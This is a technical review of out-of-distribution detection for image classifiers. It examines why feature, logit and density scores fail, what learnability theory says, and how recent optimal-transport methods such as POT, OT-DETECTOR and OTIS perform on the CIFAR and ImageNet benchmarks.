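But the useful directions depend on the unknown images. The best 32 directions for detecting ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. Some existing scores, such as ViM and relative Mahalanobis, try to discount irrelevant directions using ID data alone. Relative Mahalanobis does this by subtracting the distance to the centre of all the training data. On the transformers, neither score was much better than plain Mahalanobis, and sometimes they were worse.

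### Unsure which label, or unsure whether any label fits?

A photograph of a desk may show both a keyboard and a monitor, which are separate ImageNet classes. The image is clearly ID, but a classifier will likely split its probability between the two labels. Li and colleagues call this label uncertainty and distinguish it from OOD uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the image shows any known class.

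Logit scores had an AUROC of only about 60% when separating ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet photographs to which human annotators found that several labels apply. The softmax score reaches about 80% when the comparison includes all kinds of ImageNet photographs. Scores can also mistake unknown images for known ones. Classifiers labelled pictures of stripes from Textures as confidently as real ImageNet objects, and every logit score was close to chance on these pictures. Over 14 models and three OOD datasets, the softmax score accepted an average of 66.5% of the unknown images at the usual 95% threshold.

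Their evidence from text is weaker. They tested BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither. Detectors using its logit scores accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from SNLI, a dataset drawn from image captions, which is no better than chance. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so its pairs are ID in the sense used here and a detector of new classes should accept them. QNLI is a fairer test because its labels mark whether a sentence answers a question. The paper reports an FPR95 on QNLI of 83% to 88% in its table but 92% in its text.

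The distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty is sound, but we can't use it to predict how often a detector will fail. If label uncertainty usually rises on unknown objects, a score that measures it can help find them, as the softmax score's 80% suggests, just as a temperature reading can help find an infection.

### Can the classifier be repaired?

Li and colleagues tested several popular remedies. The easiest is to combine a feature score with a logit score, in the hope that they fail on different images. Adding the normalised Mahalanobis and softmax scores helped some models on Textures but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, which also combines features and logits, was no more consistent. If a classifier gives a dog the same features as a cat, it also gives them the same logits, so no combination of the two scores can separate them.

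Outlier exposure does change the features. On CIFAR-10, it improved detection on most datasets of new classes, but not on MNIST, whose handwritten digits look nothing like the outliers. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on known objects with a changed appearance, similar to the loss on noisy images described earlier.

Another remedy is to add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. It correctly put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups. The experiment shows that the choice of examples matters. It is weaker evidence about whether the remedy can work, because it used only two classes of outliers, while outlier exposure uses large and varied collections.

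Bayesian methods and ensembles use many possible classifiers instead of one. For parameters $\theta$, the total uncertainty about a label divides into two parts:

$$H\big(\mathbb{E}_\theta[p(y \mid x, \theta)]\big) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(p(y \mid x, \theta))\big] + I(y; \theta \mid x)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, which is largest for an even prediction. The first part, aleatoric uncertainty, is the average uncertainty of the individual classifiers. The second, epistemic uncertainty, measures how much they disagree. If two networks each give "cat" 50% and "dog" 50%, all the uncertainty is aleatoric. If one gives "cat" 100% and the other gives "dog" 100%, the average prediction is the same but all the uncertainty is epistemic. Many researchers hope that classifiers will disagree on unknown objects.

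Li and colleagues object that disagreement disappears as the training set grows, even though unknown objects can still appear. They trained a Bayesian linear layer on fixed features to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training images, the plausible parameters converged and detection worsened towards the level of a single classifier.

This is convincing for a linear layer, because enough data determine its weights, but not for a whole deep network. Two networks can agree on every known image and still disagree about a giraffe, and no amount of ID data can determine which is right. An ensemble might therefore keep some useful disagreement, but its members are not guaranteed to disagree on images of unknown classes.

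### Would a model of the images themselves do better?

A generative model learns the distribution of the training images, $p_{\text{in}}(x)$, without needing class labels. It seems natural to reject images to which it assigns a low probability density. But the probability that an image is OOD also depends on the distribution of OOD images, $p_{\text{out}}(x)$, and on their share $\pi$ of the inputs:

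$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x)}{\pi\, p_{\text{out}}(x) + (1-\pi)\, p_{\text{in}}(x)}$$

This probability rises with the ratio $p_{\text{out}}(x)/p_{\text{in}}(x)$, and a generative model of the known images estimates only the denominator.

Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with single numbers instead of images. Known inputs follow $\mathcal{N}(0,1)$, unknown ones follow $\mathcal{N}(2,1)$, and the model is $\mathcal{N}(\mu,1)$. With $\mu = 0$, the model matches the known inputs perfectly, but its AUROC is only 85.5%. As $\mu$ goes to minus infinity, the model fits the known inputs worse and worse, yet the AUROC rises to 92.1% because the density then ranks inputs only by their value, with lower values scoring higher.

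The example depends on knowing where the unknown inputs are. If they follow $\mathcal{N}(-2,1)$ instead, the absurd model's AUROC is 7.9%, while the accurate model's is still 85.5%. An accurate model is therefore the safer choice for someone who doesn't know which unknown inputs to expect.

The failures are larger on real images. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) lists an AUROC of 9.1% for the likelihood from a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, with CIFAR-10 as the known images and house numbers as the unknown ones. This means that when a CIFAR-10 image was paired with a house number, the house number got the higher likelihood about nine times out of ten. Reversing the score would fix this case but would lower the AUROC on celebrity portraits from 57.4% to 42.6%.

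Improving the generative model doesn't reliably improve detection. Li and colleagues compared normalizing flows, which are generative models that compute an exact density, after training them on celebrity portraits. As the models' likelihood on known images improved, they first got better at detecting CIFAR-10 images, then worse. A diffusion model trained on ImageNet did fairly well on iNaturalist but failed badly on Textures. It could often reconstruct Textures images from noisy copies, even though it had never trained on them. Li and colleagues think such models learn low-level pixel patterns that many kinds of image share.

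Density also depends on distinctions that a user may not care about. Suppose a training set has as many cats as dogs, but the cats belong to 10 breeds and the dogs to 1,000. Each dog breed is then 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so a model of the individual breeds rates an ordinary dog as much more unusual than an ordinary cat. Neither is OOD for a user who wants to detect animals other than cats and dogs.

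Some detectors instead measure typicality, meaning whether an input resembles a typical sample. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples from a standard Gaussian have a length close to $\sqrt{3072} \approx 55$. The centre has the highest density, but its length is zero, so it is highly atypical. Yet the centre is typical if we measure the average coordinate instead, because that is near zero for ordinary samples too. Li and colleagues conclude that measuring typicality also requires choosing which properties of the input matter.

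A good reply to the formula above is that if no image belongs to both distributions, a perfect model of the known images assigns zero density to every unknown one, so density alone detects them all. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier work along these lines by Lily Zhang and others, which attributes the failures to small errors in the estimated density rather than to the use of density itself. But the training data contain no unknown images, so we can't use them to tell which of several estimates is right for those images.

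### When can detection be learned?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask when a detector trained only on ID data is certain to approach the best possible one as the training set grows. Their definition requires this for every combination of ID and OOD distributions under consideration. Let $\alpha$ be the share of OOD inputs, and let $R^{\text{in}}$ and $R^{\text{out}}$ be a detector's error on known and unknown inputs. A necessary condition is that, for every $\alpha$,

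$$\inf_h \big[(1-\alpha) R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha R^{\text{out}}(h)\big] = (1-\alpha) \inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha \inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

In other words, a single detector $h$ must come as close as we like to the lowest error on both kinds of input at once. The condition fails if the two distributions overlap. Suppose that known images are half type A and half type B, and unknown images are half type B and half type C. Accepting everything gives no errors on known images, and rejecting everything gives none on unknown ones, so the right-hand side is zero. But every detector makes some errors on type B. If 20% of inputs are unknown, accepting B is best, with an error of 10%. If 80% are unknown, rejecting B is best, and accepting it gives an error of 40%. The training images contain no information about which case applies.

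AUROC doesn't depend on the share of unknown inputs, but the 2024 paper shows that overlap between known and unknown inputs can make detection unlearnable by that measure too. Suppose known images are half A and half B, and the unknown images are either all A or all B. Ranking B as more likely to be known than A gives an AUROC of 75% in the first case and 25% in the second, counting ties as half. The opposite ranking reverses these results. Training on known images alone provides no way to choose between the two rankings.

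For the neural networks that Fang and colleagues analyse, detection is learnable over all non-overlapping distributions only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7398}$ different colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, so the guarantee has little practical value. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the negative result by proving that separation without a minimum gap isn't enough to make detection learnable, even if a detector can take any form and the amount of training data it needs can vary between distributions.

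The answer changes if every unknown input is more than a distance $\tau$ from every known one. A detector can then accept whatever lies within $\tau$ of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unknown input, and it rejects fewer and fewer known ones as the training set grows. If the known inputs also occupy a region of limited size, Garov and Chaudhuri can bound in advance how many examples are needed. They obtain similar results without the minimum distance when the probability density is smooth enough. Fang and colleagues show that the nearest-neighbour score works for far-OOD detection under similar conditions, but they leave the near-OOD case open.

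The theory supports Li and colleagues in ruling out a detector that works for all possible unknown inputs. But it contradicts the strongest form of their claim about feature scores, because distance from the training examples is exactly the right thing to measure when there is a gap between known and unknown objects. Whether there is a gap depends on the space in which we measure distance, since unknown objects may be far from known ones in one network's features and mixed in with them in another's.

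### Irreducible for which features?

If a network gives two images identical features, any score computed from those features will be the same for both. Some errors are therefore irreducible for such scores, but the limit comes from the features. The three-class network confused dogs with cats, while an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, trained on both, separates most of them, so the images contain enough information to tell most of them apart.

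The oracle doesn't measure this limit exactly, either. It can only draw a flat boundary, so the true irreducible error can be smaller than the oracle's error. For example, if known images form a cluster and unknown ones form a ring around it, a linear classifier is near chance while a simple distance score is nearly perfect. The true error can also be larger for a detector of new classes, because the oracle may learn to recognise a dataset's cameras or cropping, as the fitted detectors that Lee and Kang tested did. ImageNet-OOD limits this second problem because its images were collected in the same way as the known ones.

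*Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) makes a direct comparison on one set of features, and its results suggest that the oracle's advantage is often real. The known classes were those of CIFAR-100 and the unknown ones those of CIFAR-10, which come from the same source. For a ResNet-50, a linear classifier with access to OOD labels had an AUROC of 95.3%, while the better of the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores had 63.5%. The features contained most of the information needed to separate known from unknown classes, but scores fitted only to known images couldn't use it. Balachandran's explanation is that the Mahalanobis score's AUROC depends on how far the unknown class has moved after rescaling, not on the direction it moved.

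That failure comes from the network as well as the score. Barkley and colleagues tested the same two datasets with features from DINOv3, a large vision model trained without class labels. They scored the images with ReSCOPED, which trains a small diffusion model on the known images' features and measures how typical a new image's features are. They reached an AUROC of 94.3% without retraining DINOv3, giving it OOD examples or using the known images' class labels.

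They also tried a much simpler score, which fits one Gaussian to the features of all the known images and measures a test image's Mahalanobis distance to its centre. The table gives AUROC in per cent for three sizes of DINOv3 on SSB-hard and NINCO, two test sets of difficult new classes.

| DINOv3 size | Score | CIFAR-10 v. CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 v. SSB-hard | ImageNet-200 v. NINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
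| Small | Mahalanobis | 86.4 | 71.4 | 70.0 |
| Small | ReSCOPED | 86.4 | 61.7 | 61.2 |
| Base | Mahalanobis | 92.3 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| Base | ReSCOPED | 91.9 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Large | Mahalanobis | 97.0 | 86.5 | 90.8 |
| Large | ReSCOPED | 96.9 | 85.5 | 91.0 |

With the large model, the choice of score hardly matters. A single Gaussian is also a generative model, though a crude one, and its distance score ranks images by density. It separated CIFAR-10 from house numbers with an AUROC of 98.3%, compared with 9.1% for the diffusion model's pixel likelihood. So density can work well as a score if the features suit the task.

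Scale is only part of the explanation. With the Mahalanobis score, the small DINOv3 averages about 71% on the two ImageNet-200 tests, and the large one averages 88.7%. In OpenOOD v1.5, an ordinary classifier reached 83.3% with the plain softmax score. Labels help a small network, but a good enough general model can do without them.

Li and colleagues had also tested larger models and found slower progress. Their largest was ViT-G/14, a version of DINOv3's predecessor DINOv2 trained on a huge collection of web images. Its oracle was still more than 5 points below a perfect AUROC on ImageNet-OOD, and the best practical score was lower still. At the 95% threshold, its softmax score accepted most of the unknown images (56.2%), though fewer than an ordinary ResNet-50 did (77.4%).

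Large models may also do well because they have already trained on the "unknown" objects. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for classifiers trained on ImageNet-21K, the collection that supplied ImageNet-OOD. Such training is fair if the user only wants to know whether an image shows one of their own classes, since most unexpected objects in practice are familiar to somebody. But it makes the results a poor guide to performance on objects that are new to the large model too.

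The first three premises largely hold as descriptions of what can go wrong. Training on a few classes can discard the information a detector needs, and neither distance nor label uncertainty is the same as being OOD. The fourth premise is too strong because, although changing the score often achieves little, changing the features can turn a near-failure into a success without any OOD examples.

### What should a detector's designer do?

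Li and colleagues first advise deciding whether a system should detect changes in appearance or cope with them. They consider a classifier's predictions a poor signal of such changes, because a good classifier should predict the same class when only appearance changes. For new classes, they consider an "anything else" class the most natural solution, but only if its training examples represent what the system will encounter. They doubt that this is possible in settings such as driving, where the surprises differ every time. They also recommend pretraining on many classes, though this does not fully solve the problem, and call for methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from another distribution.

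Such an estimate needs an assumption about the other distribution, as the formula for $P(\text{OOD} \mid x)$ shows. Vision-language models are one source of such assumptions. *Debiased Negative Mining Improves Out-of-distribution Detection with Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses CLIP to compute its score from the known labels and an unlabelled outside corpus, so the score can use information about what lies outside the known classes. The quality of the assumption depends on the corpus, much as outlier exposure depends on its auxiliary images.

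*OODBench* (2026) argues that the idea of an unseen category is not well defined for these models, because their training data cover an open-ended range of things and nobody can verify what is missing. This is a serious problem if "unknown" means unknown to CLIP, but less serious if the user supplies the list of known classes, because whether an image shows one of those classes doesn't depend on what CLIP was trained on.

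## What do optimal transport and other newer scores add?

Better features often improve detection more than a better score does, but most new methods still change the score. Since 2024, several have used optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another with the least total movement. Optimal transport is appealing because it can compare a whole group of test images with the known ones, while a nearest-neighbour score is computed for each test image separately.

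### Moving one set of points onto another

Suppose we have some reference points, such as training images or class averages, and some test images. Reference point $i$ holds a mass $a_i$ and test image $j$ needs a mass $b_j$, and both sets of masses add up to 1. The cost matrix $C$ gives the cost $C_{ij}$ of moving one unit of mass from $i$ to $j$, usually a distance between their features. A transport plan $P$ specifies how much mass $P_{ij} \geq 0$ goes from $i$ to $j$. It has to use up all the mass and meet every need, which gives the marginal constraints:

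$$\sum_j P_{ij} = a_i, \qquad \sum_i P_{ij} = b_j$$

The optimal plan is the one with the lowest total cost, $\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij}$.

For example, take a cat-and-dog classifier whose two reference points are the average features of its training cats and dogs. The test batch is one photo of a cat and one of a kettle. All four masses are 1/2, and the costs are:

| | Cat photo | Kettle photo |
|---|---|---|
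| Cat reference | 0 | 3 |
| Dog reference | 2 | 3 |

The constraints leave one free variable, the mass $p$ that goes from the cat reference to the cat photo. The remaining $\tfrac12 - p$ of the cat mass must go to the kettle, and the dog mass must split into $\tfrac12 - p$ for the cat photo and $p$ for the kettle. The total transport cost is $2.5 - 2p$, which reaches its minimum of 1.5 at $p = \tfrac12$. All the dog mass then goes to the kettle, even though the kettle is no closer to dogs than to cats, because the batch contains no dog and the plan must move all the mass.

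Finding the exact optimum is slow for large sets. The usual shortcut, entropic regularisation, adds a reward for spreading the mass out:

$$\min_P \; \sum_{i,j} C_{ij} P_{ij} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} P_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

under the same constraints, with $\lambda > 0$. Setting the derivatives to zero shows that the solution has the form

$$P_{ij} = u_i K_{ij} v_j, \qquad K_{ij} = e^{-C_{ij}/\lambda}$$

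with one unknown multiplier $u_i$ per reference point and one $v_j$ per test image. The Sinkhorn iteration finds them by alternating two steps, starting with every $v_j = 1$:

$$u_i \leftarrow \frac{a_i}{\sum_j K_{ij} v_j}, \qquad v_j \leftarrow \frac{b_j}{\sum_i K_{ij} u_i}$$

Updating $u$ makes the reference points send out the right amounts, but the test images then receive the wrong amounts. Updating $v$ corrects the amounts received and makes the amounts sent wrong again, but by less each time. In the example with $\lambda = 1$, the cat reference sends out 0.358 after one round and 0.470 after two, approaching 0.5. In the final plan, it sends 0.366 to the cat photo and 0.134 to the kettle, while the dog reference sends 0.134 to the cat photo and 0.366 to the kettle.

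### Reading uncertainty off the plan

Feng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples via Conditional Distribution Entropy with Optimal Transport*, use optimal transport to move mass from the training images to the test images. For each test image, they compute the entropy of the shares of mass it receives from the training images. They treat high entropy as a sign that the image is OOD, because they expect a known image to draw its mass from a few similar training images and an unknown one to draw from many.

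The form of the solution shows what this score measures. The share of test image $j$'s mass that comes from training image $i$ is

$$q_i = \frac{u_i \, e^{-C_{ij}/\lambda}}{\sum_k u_k \, e^{-C_{kj}/\lambda}}$$

This is a softmax over training images with an extra weight $u_i$ on each. Adding the same amount to all of a test image's costs doesn't change the shares, so the entropy depends on whether some training images are much closer than others, not on how close the closest ones are. The rest of the batch affects the score only through the weights.

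Those weights can make detection worse. In the example, the dog reference needs a weight about 2.7 times that of the cat reference to distribute all its mass. The cat photo's shares are then 0.73 and 0.27 and the kettle's are 0.27 and 0.73, so both have an entropy of 0.58. With equal weights, the entropy would have been 0.37 for the cat and 0.69 for the kettle, which correctly ranks the kettle higher. A batch of two images without a dog is an extreme case, but the constraints always assume that the batch contains the known classes in the same proportions as the reference set.

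The weights helped considerably in Feng and colleagues' experiments, which used CIFAR-100 as the known classes and CIFAR-10 as the unknown ones. With a network trained to pull features of the same class together, their method reached an AUROC of 84.2%, compared with 70.1% for nearest neighbours. With ordinary training the lead was smaller, 80.6% against 76.9%. FPR95 was still 77.0% in the better of the two cases. Removing the transport step lowered AUROC from 84.2% to 54.4%, so the entropy is nearly useless without the constraints.

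One possible reason is that half of the test images were unknown and came from the same ten classes. If these unknown images are close to the same training images, the constraints lower the weights of those training images, and the unknown images have to draw on more distant ones. A single unknown image in a large batch wouldn't have this effect. When Feng and colleagues varied the number of test images, their score beat a Mahalanobis-distance detector once there were more than 32.

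### Reading the cost instead

*Prototype-Based Optimal Transport for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Ke, Chen and colleagues (2024), comes from the same laboratory. The method, POT, replaces the training images with one prototype per class, the average of the class's features. This makes the computation much faster and ensures that every class is represented. Each prototype's mass is its class's share of the training set. POT then measures how much each test image contributes to the total cost:

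$$T_j = \sum_i C_{ij} P_{ij}$$

In the example, the cat photo contributes 0.27 and the kettle 1.5, so the cost separates two images that the entropy could not.

An unknown image close to the prototypes will still have a low cost. To catch more of these, POT invents outliers. It takes the average feature vector $M$ of the test batch and, for each prototype $\mu_c$, places a virtual outlier on the far side of $M$:

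$$o_c = \mu_c + \omega (M - \mu_c), \qquad \omega > 1$$

It then computes a second transport cost $T_j^*$ to these outliers and uses $T_j - T_j^*$ as the final score. A higher score means an image is more likely to be OOD. The reasoning is that unknown images pull the batch average away from the prototypes, so the direction from a prototype to $M$ points towards the unknown images.

How well this works should depend on what share of the batch is unknown. Suppose the only prototype is at 0 on a number line, known images are around 0, unknown images are around 4, and $\omega = 1.5$. If half the batch is unknown, $M$ is 2 and the virtual outlier is at 3. Leaving out a constant factor, a known image at 1 scores $1 - 2 = -1$ and an unknown one at 4 scores $4 - 1 = 3$. If only 5% of the batch is unknown, $M$ is 0.2 and the virtual outlier is at 0.3, among the known images. Both images then score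 0.3. The distance to the prototype alone would rank them correctly, so the virtual outlier makes detection worse here.

Ke and colleagues tested POT on OpenOOD in random batches of 512 images. The table gives AUROC in per cent. NAC-UE scores each image by how typical its pattern of active neurons is. DDE estimates how the distribution of the test images differs from that of the training images, so like POT it needs many test images, but it doesn't use transport.

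| Method | CIFAR-100, near-OOD | CIFAR-100, far-OOD | ImageNet, near-OOD | ImageNet, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 80.2 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 85.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.2 | 82.4 | 70.6 | 90.1 |
| NAC-UE | 75.7 | 87.0 | 74.7 | 95.3 |
| DDE | 80.8 | 95.1 | 59.7 | 80.6 |
| POT | 86.5 | 96.7 | 80.8 | 96.2 |

(The ImageNet columns are for a ResNet-50.)

On far-OOD inputs with CIFAR-100, POT and DDE, the two methods that compare groups of images, are well ahead of the rest. DDE is nearly as good as POT, so most of the gain there seems to come from using many test images at once, not from transport. Using many images isn't enough on ImageNet, where DDE does worse than the plain softmax. POT's near-OOD average on ImageNet combines an 11-point gain over the softmax on SSB-hard with a loss on NINCO, where POT reaches 78.1% and the softmax 80.0%.

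POT performs worse with smaller batches. On ImageNet's far-OOD sets, with a vision transformer, its AUROC fell from 96.8% with batches of 512 to 93.2% with batches of 32. That is about level with NAC-UE, which can score one image at a time. Ke and colleagues also tried POT without any training images, using the weights of the classifier's last layer as prototypes. This version lost only about 2 points on both CIFAR-100 groups, so it is useful when the training data are private.

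### When the reference points are words

A CLIP user may have class names but no training images. *OT-DETECTOR* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses the names as the reference points. CLIP turns each name, in a phrase such as "a photo of a jay", into a feature vector. The transport cost between an image and a name is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors. All names have equal mass, and so do all test images.

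The detection score is a weighted average of two numbers from the transport plan: the largest mass that an image exchanges with any single name, and 1 minus the image's contribution to the total cost, the quantity that POT uses. The constraints fix the total mass that each image exchanges with the names, so images can differ only in how that mass is distributed among them. Liu and colleagues nevertheless expect an unknown image to exchange little mass with the names. By the formula for $q_i$, the largest mass is a maximum softmax probability with an extra weight on each name. Without the weights, it would be MCM, the softmax score for CLIP, at a particular temperature (a setting that makes the softmax sharper or flatter).

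Before computing the plan, OT-DETECTOR takes 256 random crops of each image and keeps those that CLIP gives the same label as the full image. Of those, it averages the features of the 20 with the clearest labels. The next table shows how much each part contributes, measured by FPR95 in per cent. The known classes are all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and the figures are averages over iNaturalist, Textures and two scene collections, SUN and Places.

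| Score | Whole image | Selected crops |
|---|---|---|
| MCM | 42.7 | 38.7 |
| Largest mass | 31.3 | 27.9 |
| Transport cost | 43.8 | 29.3 |
| Both | 29.5 | 23.7 |

On whole images, replacing MCM with the largest mass as the score lowers FPR95 by 11 points. This is the most direct estimate of what the constraints add to a softmax score, although a different temperature may explain part of the drop. The benchmark also suits the constraints unusually well because ImageNet's test photographs are spread evenly over the classes, so giving every class name the same mass is exactly right for the known images. That assumption would be wrong for a wildlife camera that photographs 500 deer for every lynx.

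The best figure of 23.7% also depends on information that a user wouldn't have, because Liu and colleagues chose the balance between the two numbers separately for each OOD dataset. With equal weights, their results give an average FPR95 of 25.1% and an AUROC of 94.1%. NegLabel, an earlier method that also compares each image with thousands of words unrelated to the known classes, does about as well (25.4% and 94.2%) and doesn't need a batch.

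OT-DETECTOR outperforms the other methods more clearly when the unknown classes resemble the known ones. With 100 known ImageNet classes and 10 unknown ones, its FPR95 was 22.6%, compared with 40.2% for NegLabel and 66.4% for MCM. Without the crops, its FPR95 rose to 32.7%.

Liu and colleagues introduced the crops partly because unknown objects often share a background with known ones. It is doubtful that cropping helps with this. If CLIP labels a tractor in a pasture "cow" because of the grass, the crops that best match that label may be the ones with the most grass.

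### Transport with nothing to decide

Two other methods describe their scores as transport, but they involve little or no choice of transport plan. Gao, He and Pu (2025), in *Detecting OOD Samples via Optimal Transport Scoring Function*, propose OTOD, which scores each test image separately and uses no training images. It scales the image's feature, logit and softmax probability vectors to length 1 each. For each vector, it computes the transport distances to a mean vector and to a vector of zeros, and keeps the smaller distance. The score is minus the average of these three distances.

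The natural reading of a distance like this treats the entries of a vector as points on a number line. The distance to zero is then the average absolute value of the entries. For the vector $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ this is 0.25, and for $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, which has the same length, it is 0.5. So among vectors of the same length, the distance measures how evenly a vector is spread over its entries. When applied to the probabilities, it measures something close to what the maximum softmax probability already measures.

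The results fit this reading. With a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10 as the known classes, OTOD had an FPR95 of 34.5% and an AUROC of 90.4% over six OOD datasets, against 38.7% and 89.9% for the plain softmax. With CIFAR-100, its AUROC of 80.0% was within 0.1 points of the energy score's. The features alone gave 74.5%, and adding the logits and probabilities raised it to 80.0%. Gao and colleagues also prove an upper limit on how far the average feature scores of known and unknown images can differ, but this doesn't guarantee that they differ at all.

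*Geometry over Density* (Li, Qin and colleagues, 2026) presents UFCOD, a method that compares each test image with about 100 known ones. UFCOD describes an image by two numbers from a diffusion model. It adds noise to the image at ten levels, and the model predicts the noise at each level. One number is the total size of the predictions, and the other is how much they change from one level to the next. The model was trained only on celebrity portraits, but UFCOD uses it for every task without retraining.

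For a test image at distances $d_1, \dots, d_m$ from the known images, the score is

$$s = \min_{\gamma} \Big[ \sum_i \gamma_i d_i - T\,H(\gamma) \Big] = -T \log \sum_i e^{-d_i/T}$$

where the shares $\gamma_i$ add up to 1, $H$ is their entropy and $T$ is a temperature. Here higher scores mean more likely OOD. Li and colleagues call this the regularised transport distance from the test image to the reference set, in which every image has the same mass. But with those masses fixed there would be nothing to minimise, since the test image would have to exchange the same amount with each reference image. Their formula lets the shares vary freely, so nearly all the mass goes to the closest image.

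With two reference images at distances 1 and 3 and $T = 0.5$, the score is

$$-0.5 \log\big(e^{-2} + e^{-6}\big) \approx 0.99$$

and 98% of the mass goes to the closer image. With equal masses, the transport cost would be $(1 + 3)/2 = 2$. So UFCOD's score is a soft version of the distance to the nearest neighbour, and any advantage it has must come from the features.

Those features distinguish datasets well. Over 12 pairs of datasets, such as portraits against house numbers, UFCOD's average AUROC was 93.7%, slightly better than the 93.1% of an earlier diffusion method, DiffPath. But with CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the unknown, it was 54.7%. (The paper gives 77.4% for this pair in another passage, but the main results and the discussion of failures both give 54.7%.) Li and colleagues conclude that UFCOD suits new kinds of objects better than changes of appearance. The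 CIFAR result suggests the opposite, because the two datasets contain different objects but look very similar in style.

### What does a batch add over nearest neighbours?

The three methods that do solve a transport problem add to an ordinary distance or softmax score through their marginal constraints. These constraints force the test images to be divided among the reference points, so an image's score depends on what else is in the batch. This provides extra information when the batch is large, has known classes in the expected proportions, and contains many similar unknown images. An operator who checks a day's photographs every evening could use this information.

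A detector in a car can't wait for a few hundred images before it judges one. Batches also make scores harder to interpret, because an image's score depends on the other images in its batch. In the two-by-two example, the cat photo contributed 0.27 to the cost when it shared a batch with a kettle. If a dog photo replaces the kettle, with a cost of 2 from the cat reference and 0 from the dog reference, the cat photo's contribution drops to 0.12. A threshold of 0.2 would therefore reject the cat photo in the batch with the kettle and accept it in the batch with the dog. If the user sets a threshold on batches of known images only, the share of known images it rejects can change when unknown ones arrive.

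The papers tested the effect of batch size on their scores much more thoroughly than the effect of batch composition. All three report that larger batches help. But none of their main experiments reduces the share of unknown images to the few per cent that many users would expect, and each test set usually contains unknown images from a single dataset. DART, the method with moving prototypes, lost most of its advantage when five unknown datasets were mixed, and POT's virtual outliers could have the same weakness because they rely on one average for the whole batch. A fair comparison would also have to consider that the baselines use only one image at a time.

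However large the batch is, transport can't recover information that the features lack, so it wouldn't help the network that confused dogs with cats.

### Using transport to make outliers

Optimal transport can also change the classifier itself. It can assign labels to unlabelled images during training. In *Optimal Transport-Induced Samples against Out-of-Distribution Overconfidence*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2026) use it to generate artificial outliers, which they call OTIS.

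The optimal transport method first trains an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and rebuilds the image from it. It then transports a continuous distribution, such as a uniform one, onto the codes of the training images. Each code $y_i$ receives the mass from one region, called a cell, which contains the points $z$ where $\langle y_i, z\rangle + h_i$ is larger than the same expression for any other code. The method adjusts the offsets $h_i$ until all cells hold equal mass.

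In a one-dimensional example, optimal transport maps the uniform distribution between 0 and 1 onto two training images with codes 2 and 10. Everything below 0.5 moves to 2 and everything above it moves to 10, so the destination jumps at the boundary, 0.5. Tang and colleagues argue that images from around such jumps mix features of several classes, and that classifiers tend to be overconfident about them. They keep the 10% of boundaries where the two codes differ most in direction.

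To make an outlier, the method draws a random point and mixes the two codes, weighting each by how close the point is to the centre of its cell. In the example, where the centres are 0.25 and 0.75, a point at 0.45 is 0.2 from one and 0.3 from the other. This gives weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and a new code of $0.6 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 10 = 5.2$, which the autoencoder turns into an image. Such images make up half of every training batch, and the classifier learns to give them flat predictions, as in outlier exposure. Every outlier is therefore a blend of two training images, and the transport map determines which two.

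On a CIFAR-10 classifier, the effect depended heavily on the kind of unknown image. Average confidence fell from 84.2% to 13.2% on house numbers, close to the 10% minimum for ten classes, but only from 86.0% to 64.8% on CIFAR-100 images. At the 95% threshold, the trained classifier accepted 1.2% of the house numbers and 63.4% of the CIFAR-100 images. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, an ordinary ResNet-18 with the softmax score accepted 59.8% of the CIFAR-100 images, so the training brought no visible gain on new classes from a familiar source.

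A rebuilt image loses some fine detail, and the classifier may partly have learned to give lower confidence to images that look rebuilt. This can't be the whole explanation, because blending codes without the transport map worked much worse. Gains were also small on ImageNet. FPR95 fell by less than 4 points on four of the five OOD sets and rose slightly on Textures, while the classifier's error rate increased from 23.9% to 26.4%. Tang and colleagues call the effect on accuracy a favourable trade-off, but the added errors might outweigh the better detection for a user who mostly sees known objects.

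### New classes from a familiar source

None of the six papers, which cover conditional distribution entropy, POT, OT-DETECTOR, OTOD, UFCOD and OTIS, includes a semantically coherent split or spurious OOD inputs among its main benchmarks, so their headline gains are weak evidence that the methods avoid either failure. The nearest substitute is the pair of CIFAR datasets, which share a source but no classes. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with CIFAR-100 as the known classes. All results use a ResNet-18, but each paper trained its own networks. The softmax and nearest-neighbour figures come from Ke and colleagues.

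| Score | House numbers (different source) | CIFAR-10 (same source) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 78.7 | 78.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 84.3 | 77.0 |
| OTOD | 82.0 | 78.9 |
| Conditional distribution entropy | 97.6 | 84.2 |
| POT | 99.4 | 87.5 |

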